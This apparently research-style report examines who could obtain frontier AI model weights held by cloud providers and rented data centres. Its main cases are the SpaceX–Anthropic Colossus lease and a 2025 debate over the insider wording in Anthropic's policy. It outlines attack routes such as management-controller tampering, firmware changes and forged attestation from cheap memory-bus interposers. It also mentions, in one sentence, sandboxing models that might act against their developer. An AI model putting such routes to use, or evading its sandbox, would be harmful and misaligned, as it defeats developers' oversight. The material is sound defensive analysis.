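Google's relationship with OpenAI began with rented computing capacity. The two companies finalized the deal in May 2025, and in July OpenAI added Google Cloud to its published list of suppliers, which already included Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025). Customers who rent servers usually administer them themselves, so the deal gives Google physical custody of any OpenAI weights stored on its servers but probably no operational access.

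The April 2026 amendment also lets OpenAI sell its models through Google's cloud. Google could run the models in its own accounts, as Amazon does, which would give it operational access. Or OpenAI could run them on Google's machines, as Anthropic does with some Claude models on Azure, which would give Google only physical custody. Customers might notice little difference, since in both cases the model would appear in Google's catalogue and on Google's bill. The 2025 supply deal is not evidence for either arrangement.

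The table compares the services whose operator is known.

| Service | Who runs the model | Does the cloud company have custody? | Does it have operational access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude or OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Only if Anthropic uses servers in Amazon's buildings | No |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Yes | No, provided Microsoft's technicians cannot get into the servers |
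| Claude on Microsoft Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Only if Anthropic uses servers in Microsoft's buildings | No |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Yes | Yes |

For the last row, InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, which agrees with the evidence from Microsoft's own chips.

### Microsoft's licence for its own weights

In November 2026 Microsoft offered to license companies to use and adapt the weights of its own MAI models, provided they run the models only in Azure (Dobler 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, on the German trade site Dr. Web). Bedrock's customers do not get this right. Microsoft's licensees have a legal right that covers the weights themselves, but they do not have custody because the files stay in Microsoft's data centres.

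The customer's operational access depends on who administers the machines that hold the adapted model. If the customer rents ordinary servers in Azure and loads the weights there, its engineers can read the files and run them as they like. The Azure-only rule would then be mostly a promise, since an engineer could copy the files out. Microsoft could enforce the rule technically by releasing the decryption key only to approved Azure machines, or by training and running the model itself. In the last case, the customer would submit examples and receive answers, much as on Bedrock, and would in practice gain little beyond the wording of its licence.

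The restriction also benefits Microsoft commercially, because every customer that adapts an MAI model has to keep buying Azure computing power to run it, whereas a company that downloads an open model such as Kimi K3 can run it on any cloud.

### What the no-access claims cover

AWS wrote that no operator can reach customers' prompts or completions in Mantle, but it did not make the same statement about model weights. The design should still protect weights to some extent. An employee who cannot sign in to a server cannot easily copy the model from its memory, and attestation makes it harder to swap in altered software unnoticed. But a copy of the model also exists in storage, and other copies pass through the upload and fine-tuning systems. Each of these has its own permissions, and AWS's claim about the inference servers does not cover them.

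The older claims about Nitro cover even less of what happens on Bedrock. Amazon designed Nitro so that its staff cannot get into servers that customers rent. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design at Amazon's request and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine the company's claims. This is useful evidence for a developer that rents servers and runs its own model. On Bedrock, however, Amazon's own Bedrock team runs the model, so it takes the customer's place. Nitro keeps other Amazon staff out of that team's servers, but by itself it does not keep out the team. Mantle is meant to close this gap, but NCC Group's review predates it by more than two years.

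If nobody can log in to Mantle, the employees with the most power over the weights are those who write, approve and sign its software. A signature proves that an update came through the approved process, but it doesn't protect the weights if someone inside that process adds code that copies the model out, or if Amazon's management decides to change what the software does. The number of people who must approve a software release therefore matters at least as much to the weights' security as the number who can open a remote session.

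AWS has also made exceptions to the no-access rule for prompts. Its support answer on Bedrock says no human has access to inputs and outputs, but according to its abuse detection page, AWS staff can read flagged traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1. The support answer was probably accurate when AWS wrote it. Amazon later added the exception because Anthropic required it, and customers must agree to it before they can use the models. Their consent makes the change easier to defend, but the change also shows that the promise is a product policy Amazon can revise.

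Outside auditors test some of this. Amazon's SOC reports, in which an accounting firm examines whether a company's stated controls work, cover Bedrock. Such audits are better evidence of daily practice than a review of a design on paper, though their main purpose is to reassure customers about their data. Public safety commitments are weaker evidence. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies, including Microsoft, against 65 criteria, among them protection against model theft. The median score was 18 percent, and they cautioned that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does.

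A developer could get firmer assurance by checking the attestation on its own key server, which would release the decryption key only to machines running software the developer had approved. Amazon then could not load the weights into a modified system without the developer noticing.

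## Rented data centres, and whether the host's staff count as insiders

Amazon holds copies of the models on Bedrock because it runs them for customers. Other hosts only rent a developer a hall of servers and supply the electricity and cooling. The developer installs its own software, loads its own weights and serves its customers from there. The host has no licence to the model and no part in running it, but it still has physical custody of the weights. How much that matters depends on whether its staff could use their access to the hall to obtain the weights.

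### SpaceX and Anthropic

The clearest example is a deal between two competitors. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026, along with the Grok models and two very large data-centre clusters in the Memphis area, Colossus (often called Colossus 1) and Colossus II. In May SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic, which Musk had publicly called "misanthropic" three months earlier. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia accelerators, and that xAI would keep running on Colossus II.

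SpaceX had spare capacity. An analyst told Axios that Grok's user base had never grown large enough to fill Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Anthropic, meanwhile, was so short of computing power that it was limiting its customers' use.

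Both companies disclosed the terms in filings for their planned public share sales. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a capacity of about 325,000 accelerators across both clusters, with fast networking and "exabyte-scale storage" (an exabyte is a million terabytes). The companies amended the deal several times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared SpaceX's June account with the one Anthropic filed in October.

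| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion, with less due in May and June | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Earliest notice | After the first three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
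| Notice period | 90 days, for either side | 90 days, for either side |

The original filing of May 20, which Willison quoted, described an agreement that either side could end on 90 days' notice, with no minimum period. When a tenant leaves, its files are still on the host's disks. SpaceX told investors that it could take the capacity back for its own projects, so the next people to use a server that had held Claude could be Grok's engineers. If Anthropic encrypts everything it stores, it can destroy the keys when it leaves instead of relying on SpaceX to wipe the disks.

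SpaceX has no licence to Claude. According to its filing, the customer keeps ownership of its AI models and the intellectual property in them. There is good evidence that the weights are at the site. Techopedia quotes Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, as announcing that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days, and a server needs the weights to run Claude. Brown did not say which versions of Claude he meant.

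Outsiders know much less about security at the site, because neither company has published the contract. In May the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it had not filed the agreements. SpaceX answered that they were ordinary business and that it did not depend on them because of the 90-day exit, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its own filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the material contracts among them, which include office leases, a chip lease and a credit agreement but no deal with SpaceX. The clauses that would matter most here are therefore private: who may enter the halls, who holds the passwords for managing the servers, whether Anthropic may inspect, and what SpaceX must erase.

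Anthropic also shares the premises. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II when it rented part of that cluster to Anthropic, and it had also agreed to provide computing power to Cursor, a programming software company. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the two companies together brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Google may be using its share for its own models, which would give SpaceX custody of a second competitor's weights, but a customer can rent accelerators for many other purposes.

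### The layers of a data centre

A host's power over the weights depends on which layers of the data centre it controls. In an ordinary cloud rental, the host controls all six layers in the table below. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole physical servers and installs its own operating system, so the host controls fewer layers.

| Layer | What someone who controls it can do | Who controls it in a bare-metal rental |
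|---|---|---|
| Building | Decide who enters; turn off cameras or power | Host |
| Hardware | Open a server, swap a part, pull out a disk or attach a recording device | Host |
| Firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system | Change how the machine starts, where the customer's software may not notice | Usually the host |
| Management network | Restart a server, watch its console or load a different operating system from another room | Usually the host |
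| Virtualization, which divides one server among several customers | Read the memory of every customer on the server | Nobody, because the host leaves this layer out |
| Storage | Copy or delete files, and read them if they are unencrypted or the host has the key | Either, depending on who runs the storage system |

The main advantage of bare metal is that it has no hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines. A hypervisor manages the memory of its virtual machines, so an administrator who controls it can usually copy that memory without interrupting them. Without a hypervisor, the host's engineers have no account on the running system and no software underneath it.

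The management network is the most important layer that remains. Most servers contain a second computer, the baseboard management controller, which stays on when the main machine is off so that technicians can repair the server remotely. Someone with the controller's password could restart a server with an altered operating system and wait for the developer's key store to send it the decryption key. A careful developer blocks this by requiring attestation before releasing the key. The controller itself can also be attacked. In 2018 security researchers showed that an intruder who took over the controller in one widely used line of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers could read the main machine's memory directly.

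Restarting a server or opening it up interrupts its work, which the developer would see. But unexpected interruptions are common at this scale. Meta counted 419 in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators, and at the same rate a site with 325,000 accelerators would have about 150 a day. If somebody took a server offline for an hour to tamper with it, the outage would be hard to tell from an ordinary failure unless the developer checked every machine returning from repair before loading weights onto it.

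SpaceX's summary of the agreements lists processors, storage and networking but not who administers them. Anthropic probably uses bare metal, at least in Colossus 1, because a hypervisor has little use in a building with one tenant. If so, only Anthropic has operational access, and SpaceX has physical custody and some means of tampering.

### CoreWeave, and who owns the chips

CoreWeave, a cloud company specializing in AI that also hosts OpenAI, has no frontier model of its own, so it has less reason to want OpenAI's. It also describes its service in more detail. The companies announced their first contract, worth up to $11.9 billion, in March 2025, and by September they had raised the total to as much as $22.4 billion.

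CoreWeave's standard product runs on bare metal with no hypervisor, but the company manages its customers' Kubernetes, the software that assigns programs to servers. A Kubernetes administrator can generally start a program on any machine in a cluster, including one that reads another program's files. Managing Kubernetes can therefore give a host power comparable to what it would have through a hypervisor. A customer of OpenAI's size may well have negotiated to run Kubernetes itself, but the companies have not said so publicly.

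CoreWeave leases most of its buildings, so the company that guards the doors is often a property firm that has never dealt with OpenAI. There can also be a reseller between CoreWeave and OpenAI. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google would rent capacity from CoreWeave and sell it on to OpenAI. A model running there would be in a property firm's building, on CoreWeave's servers, under a contract with Google. The property firm and CoreWeave would share custody, since one holds the building and the other the servers. Google would have custody only if it controlled part of the site.

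According to Rijo, an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and can pay the quarterly fees with notes, a form of debt, up to a total of $42 billion. Broadcom legally owns machines that may hold Claude's weights, but ownership alone does not give it access to the building. If Broadcom repossessed the accelerators, it would find no model in them, because their memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Disks keep their contents, so the servers around the accelerators would need more care.

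Even at Colossus, the two roles may not fully coincide. SpaceX says in its filing that it owns and operates the clusters, but Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging for a separate investment company to buy Nvidia chips for Colossus II and rent them to xAI. Those investors would have a claim on the chips, while SpaceX's technicians would have free access to the building. A count of who has custody should therefore include the site's operator rather than the investors.

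### How many copies one site could hold

Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so any estimate of copies has to use another model's size. Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in, since SpaceX also expects its own next models to grow to "multiple trillions of parameters". The table uses the sizes of Kimi K3 as Moonshot AI published it, the same model at 16 bits per weight, and a hypothetical model with ten trillion parameters at eight bits each.

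The estimate assumes that all 325,000 accelerators run the same model, and that each holds about 103 gigabytes of it, as in the test of Kimi K3 on Nvidia's H200 chips. It also assumes that each copy takes up whole servers of eight accelerators and that the storage system holds exactly one exabyte.

| Size of one copy | Accelerators per copy | Copies running at once | Copies that would fit in storage |
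|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 terabytes | 16 | About 20,300 | About 641,000 |
| 5.6 terabytes | 56 | About 5,800 | About 179,000 |
| 10 terabytes | 104 | About 3,100 | 100,000 |

The real numbers are certainly lower, because some of the chips probably have less memory than an H200, Anthropic sells several models, and it may use part of the site for training. Even if only one accelerator in ten ran the largest model, the site would have between about 300 and 2,000 running copies. The October contract would raise that figure. Its monthly rent is about two and a half times June's, although the number of accelerators may have risen by less because newer chips cost more.

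The storage column is an upper limit that no developer would approach, because each site needs only a few stored copies. A developer can keep those encrypted, but the weights in running copies are readable unless the accelerators encrypt their memory, so running copies carry more risk. A thief would still need more than one server, because an eight-accelerator machine would hold only half of the smallest model in the table, a seventh of the middle one and a thirteenth of the largest. But if the serving software divides every copy in the same way, a thief could collect the missing parts from servers across the site, and thousands of copies would give a tampering technician more places to look for them.

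### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Six months before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic's critics were asking whether its data centre hosts could take the weights. The dispute concerned AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version then in force, promised that a model under ASL-3 would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included organized criminals, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and the company's own employees. It left out government programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, whom a footnote defined as those who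 have "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights".

Anthropic had widened that last exclusion on May 14, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, and described the change as a minor revision. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a government.

Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, published his objection in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He argued that Anthropic must have sent its weights to a large number of ordinary data centres, because customers could use Claude in many Amazon and Google regions. A senior executive at one of those companies could order its corporate espionage team to get the weights, and the team would have nearly unlimited physical access to the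 servers. It could alter the entry logs or divert a new copy of the model to a machine it chose. In his view, few specialists would expect an ordinary server to keep its memory secret from such a team. Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams without exempting those of its own hosts, so Habryka concluded that it was breaking its policy.

Habryka did not think a theft was likely. He guessed a 50 percent chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He compared such an attempt to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, also a crime that badly damaged the company when it was exposed. One critic replied that executives would go to prison and that the true probability was close to zero. Habryka also said that he did not consider Anthropic's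 conduct especially reckless, and that his complaint was that companies should follow their published commitments as written.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for any partner, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this held even if a host's top executives supported the theft. Clinton did not answer publicly but, according to Habryka, replied briefly in private that the May 14 change dealt with the concern.

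Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, publicly argued that the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" broadly, as security specialists often do. The US government's cybersecurity agency, for example, counts contractors, vendors and repair staff as insiders. On this reading, people at a cloud company with access to the systems would be sophisticated insiders, and the policy did not promise protection from them. He also said that at that level of capability he worried mainly about terrorists working alone or in small groups, and that espionage by a rival did not add much to the risk.

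### Fifty people or three thousand

Habryka estimated in reply that Karnofsky's definition would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders. He and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. The lower range is close to what RAND's third security level allows.

Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had "authorized access to model weights", and that people inside the company would outnumber those outside it. Habryka pointed out that this was a different test, because the footnote concerned access to systems that process the weights. A data-centre technician or executive can have access to a server without permission to read what is on it. The two men were counting different groups, so both could be correct.

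Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and still did not know why the footnote was worded differently. He also said he considered partner employees with physical access but no authorization to be in scope, which means the policy did promise protection from them. His impression was that Anthropic met that promise, although he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners.

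Once the technicians were back in scope, the definition of an insider no longer excused Anthropic from protecting the weights against them, and the remaining dispute was whether they could get the weights. Karnofsky thought this would be quite difficult for them but was not confident. Habryka thought many of them could, at least with an executive's help. By the end, Habryka had also reduced his own estimate, putting the number of people with both the opportunity and a motive in the hundreds, or perhaps only the tens, depending on whom Anthropic had authorized.

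### Weighing the two sides

Each side was right about a different phrase. Habryka had the better reading of "insider". The policy's list of attackers used the phrase "internal employees", and the document dealt separately with models in a partner's environment, where it required Anthropic to record how they would meet the same standard. A reader would not guess that the staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft counted as Anthropic's insiders. But if they did, the footnote's literal wording excluded nearly all of those who mattered, because anyone who maintains a server has access to a system that processes weights. Karnofsky sensibly rejected that result in his clarification, because it would have left the weights protected mainly against people with no access to the machines.

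Neither side produced much evidence on the facts. Clinton was in the best position to know, but he had an interest in the answer and could not give details. Habryka inferred Anthropic's arrangements from the list of regions where Claude was sold. Another participant cited NCC Group's favourable review of Amazon's Nitro design, which is good evidence that a lone technician could not get in. It is weaker evidence against Habryka's scenario, in which the company that designed the system, signs its updates and runs the buildings decides to defeat its protections.

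In 2025, Anthropic's weights were probably reasonably safe from individual employees of its hosts, but not from a host that set out to take them. That level of protection is defensible, since the large cloud companies would lose a great deal if they were caught stealing from a customer. But the policy promised protection from corporate espionage teams without qualification, and Anthropic did not show publicly that it was protected from all of them.

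Excluding insiders also had a less noticed effect on protection against outsiders, because criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account. One commenter pointed out that if the policy excluded everyone with access to the systems, it was hard to see how Anthropic could be well protected against organized crime, which the policy covered. The number of staff at the host therefore indicates how many accounts an outsider could steal, as well as how many employees might be tempted to steal the weights.

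Habryka's argument is stronger for Colossus than for the three cloud companies. His scenario depends on approval from the top, which at SpaceX means Musk, the chief executive and chairman, who SpaceX expects will hold about 82 percent of the votes after the share sale. SpaceX also develops a rival model, Grok, on the same premises, and Claude's weights would be useful for improving it. Amazon has a published design and an outside review, while the public terms of the SpaceX deal include nothing comparable.

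But SpaceX has a financial incentive not to steal Anthropic's weights. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer that supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion. Cape Fear considered the identification sound but not certain. Anthropic could give notice in early 2027, and other developers would be unlikely to rent from a company that had stolen a customer's weights. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has tried to read the weights. Anthropic could rely less on SpaceX's good behaviour by keeping its best models elsewhere or, if the chips at Colossus allow it, by encrypting them in memory.

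SpaceX adds one to the number of companies with custody of Claude, but the number of people it adds depends on the kind of access being counted. Probably nobody at SpaceX has Anthropic's permission to read the weights. Many more people could open a server, including every hardware technician on site, around the clock, and any contractors who work unsupervised. The most dangerous group, engineers who can change firmware or use the management network without a second person's approval, may be quite small. A developer that wanted to limit its exposure would first ask a host how many people are in that group.

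### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic has since restructured the policy that the two men were arguing about, starting with version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The current version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July 8. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, regular risk reports and governance. The safety levels, which were central to the 2025 version, are now in an appendix of notes.

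During the dispute, Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording on insiders. He also said he had come to doubt whether such a detailed policy was a good idea, because it was hard to know in advance which measures would matter most. The new structure is consistent with that doubt. Anthropic now describes its protections and the remaining danger in the risk reports, which the policy also opens to outside review.

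Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the security of the weights in a chapter about the danger that a model might act against the company. The section is grouped with sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment, as a way to block actions by Anthropic's own models during internal use. A technician employed by the data centre's host is a different kind of threat. To learn whether SpaceX's staff could reach Claude, a reviewer would have to ask who can restart the servers, who can change their firmware, and what Anthropic checks before it sends a key.

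## Encrypted computing: can a host hold weights it cannot read?

A developer that rents a data centre would like the host's technicians to be able to repair the servers without being able to read the data on them. Encrypting the stored files solves only part of the problem, because a processor normally has to decrypt weights before it can calculate with them. Some methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) reports that they cannot yet handle frontier-sized models.

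Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, which even the machine's operating system cannot read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this separates three roles. A cloud company such as Microsoft runs the chip, a chip maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

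### From encrypted file to running model

As in any other encrypted delivery, the encrypted files are first placed on the host's storage and the key on a separate server. The host then starts an enclave on one of its machines and loads a program that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. The program is not secret, and it must not contain any of the developer's passwords, because anyone with a copy could extract them.

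In the next step, attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and the software beneath it. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the developer has approved. If both checks pass, the server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host's machines relay the encrypted key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.

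The enclave can now decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between accelerators out of their 2025 design. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that covers them. It combines Intel's protected virtual machines with Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, and encrypts both the link from the processor to the accelerators and the links among the accelerators. The accelerators release their own session keys only after the attestation passes. A model too large for one server, like Kimi K3 in the test on H200 chips, also sends data between servers. That network needs separate encryption, although most of its traffic is intermediate results rather than weights.

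If every step works, the host has physical custody of the weights but no operational access to them. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggested keeping the key server disconnected except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

### What the developer still has to trust

Every check depends on the chip maker, because the maker's hardware holds the key that signs the attestation. If that key leaked, an attacker could forge an attestation for an unprotected machine. Someone at the maker, or someone with access to the parts before delivery, could also plant a flaw that the developer would be unlikely to find.

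Amazon fills two of the three roles in its version, Nitro Enclaves, because it both secures the hardware and runs it. Amazon promises in its service terms that no operator can get into Nitro servers, so a customer could presumably sue if Amazon broke that promise. But a developer that distrusts Amazon gains less from an Amazon attestation than from one signed by a separate chip maker.

The firmware beneath the enclave also has to be secure. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. A developer can protect itself by refusing attestations from Milan processors, if its host has enough newer machines.

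The developer has the most control over the key server, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered three places to put it. The most convenient is the host's key management service, in the developer's account. However, the host runs that service and could bypass its rules, and an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could grant themselves access with a simple edit. Running the key server on the developer's own machines avoids both problems, but the developer has to build it securely and make it check attestations correctly. The third option is to run the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, although it is hard to do on enclaves without permanent storage.

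The program inside the enclave handles readable weights, so it must not write them to a log or send them out. Attestation proves that the approved program is running, but not that the developer was right to approve it. The host has a similar concern because the same program handles its customers' data. Both need to read the source code, but whoever compiles it could still add something after that review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's first remedy is a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker could start one with a known flaw, and the key server would still send it the key.

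Enclaves protect weights only while a model is running. They do not protect stray backups, or encrypted files left on a host's disks that someone could read later by stealing the key or breaking the encryption.

### The 2025 attacks on protected memory

In the autumn of 2025, three academic studies showed that someone who can open a server can defeat its memory protection with cheap equipment. In each, researchers placed a small device between the processor and its memory modules. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's names for its protected environments, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

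| Study | Hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers; AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech and Purdue, with a security company) | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 servers | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines; signing keys from an AMD protected virtual machine |

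The third-generation Xeon servers use an older type of memory, DDR4. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) mattered more for AI because it extended the attacks to DDR5, which current servers use. The paper notes that earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and that the team's own came from second-hand markets.

All three attacks work because server processors encrypt identical data at the same memory address the same way every time, so an observer can recognize repeated values without knowing the key. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance. Chuang and colleagues added that server designs also dropped protection against tampering with memory and replaying old data. The Blackwell benchmark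 credits the hardware with detecting both, so a developer should test that claim before relying on it.

The stolen attestation keys have the most serious consequences. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the researchers had broken the attestation mechanism. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker with the key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without protection. Chuang and colleagues also ran unprotected accelerator workloads and passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

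The chip makers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the study did not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigations for the same reason. A few weeks earlier, SecurityWeek had reported that the chip makers were similarly unconcerned about Battering RAM. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors. *TEE Anchor* concluded that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic.

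### When the host is the adversary

Server enclaves rely on the data centre's operator to keep intruders away from the machines. Their makers designed them for a developer who mainly fears another customer, or a hacker who has broken into the host's network. In that situation the makers' position is reasonable, because the enclave protects against software attacks and the host's guards protect the building. This arrangement fails when the host itself is the threat, because the host then employs both the guards and the attackers. KU Leuven's researchers named data-centre maintenance staff among the people who could carry out their attack, and found that it would leave no trace.

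None of the three studies involved stealing a model. The devices sat between the processor and its memory modules, whereas modern AI accelerators keep the weights in memory inside their own package. But a host with a stolen attestation key would not need to read that memory. It could present an unprotected machine to the key server as a secure one and receive the key to the weights. The host might not need to tamper with the server that the developer rents, since an attestation key from another of its machines might work.

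Chuang and colleagues reported that some services now check where a machine is, or accept only processors on an approved list. These checks work well against a stranger with a server at home but less well against a host, whose building contains the approved processors. A list would still force the host to tamper with the developer's own machines. In a bare-metal rental, the host would also need a way around the developer's control of the operating system, whereas the TEE.fail researchers had that control on their test machines. The host's remaining routes would be the firmware and the management network, two of the layers it usually controls.

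Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarized RAND's fourth security level as requiring enclaves that are protected against physical attack, generate and store their own keys, and run inspected, signed code. By Intel's and AMD's own accounts, their current servers don't meet the first requirement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed physical attacks among the risks in June 2025, several months before the studies showed how cheap such attacks were.

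A host can now hold weights that its administrators cannot read through software, provided the processors are current and the developer runs its own key server. An outsider would most likely try to steal an administrator's account, and that account would no longer give access to the weights. A host willing to modify its own servers could probably still get the weights, and the developer might not find out. For Claude at Colossus, where the host is also a competitor, confidential computing would make theft harder and more deliberate but would not rule it out.

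Companies are adopting these methods despite the studies. Apple relies on them for models that run on Google's machines. A forecast on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gave about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch encrypted services of this kind by mid-2027. These services would mainly keep users' queries private, but a thief would have to break the same protections to get the weights.

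### The secure weight module

In 2024, RAND recommended a secure weight module, a device that would hold model weights in hardware designed to be tamper-proof. Banks already use small devices that hold cryptographic keys and compute with them without releasing the keys. Doing the same for a frontier model is much harder because the device would have to contain terabytes of weights and the accelerators that use them, and stay cool while they run.

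*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a secure processor that would monitor an AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They wanted to let countries check each other's compliance with treaties, but such an enclosure could also help keep weights from a host, since opening it to get at them would destroy the chip.

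For the 2026 agenda that ranked the module eighth in importance, Gekker and colleagues conducted structured interviews and refined the results at a workshop. Participants scored each area for importance and cost-effectiveness, and specialists wrote a chapter on each priority. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Neither the module nor confidential computing was among the six areas that participants judged most cost-effective, which included a shared library of security tools and a set of playbooks for responding to incidents.

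Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is among the security companies with a commercial interest in the agenda, and it helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave its outside reviewers the full list of conflicts of interest and asked them to check whether the method favoured anyone. The company disclosed interests in testing, auditing and standards more than in hardware, so these probably did little to raise the module's score, but a high ranking still does not show that anyone can build the module.

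### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Enclaves can also keep weights from those with good reason to examine a model, such as governments that want to test frontier models for dangerous abilities like helping to make biological weapons. The developer does not want to hand over the weights, and the government may not want to reveal its test questions, since a list of good questions about bioweapons is itself sensitive.

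*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of a secure enclave by the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied biology questions and the code to put them to the model, and OpenMined placed all three in the enclave. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the weights. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

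The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, and a public set of questions, so neither side risked exposing a secret. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly 1,900 times as many. Beers and Toner acknowledged that the largest models would need significant engineering work, but wrote that the foundational research problems were already solved. Their claim holds for the procedure, which let two organizations share control of a test, but it is too optimistic about the hardware if either side might attack the enclave. Scher and Thiergart, who considered similar tests between rival governments, warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

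The arrangement suits an evaluator that is not trying to steal the model. The institute received answers to its questions, much as a paying customer does, but did not gain the ability to run the model again. A developer could give many evaluators this kind of access without giving any of them usable weights, provided that neither the evaluator nor any hostile party controls the premises where the enclave is located.

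### Encrypted files and keys in US export law

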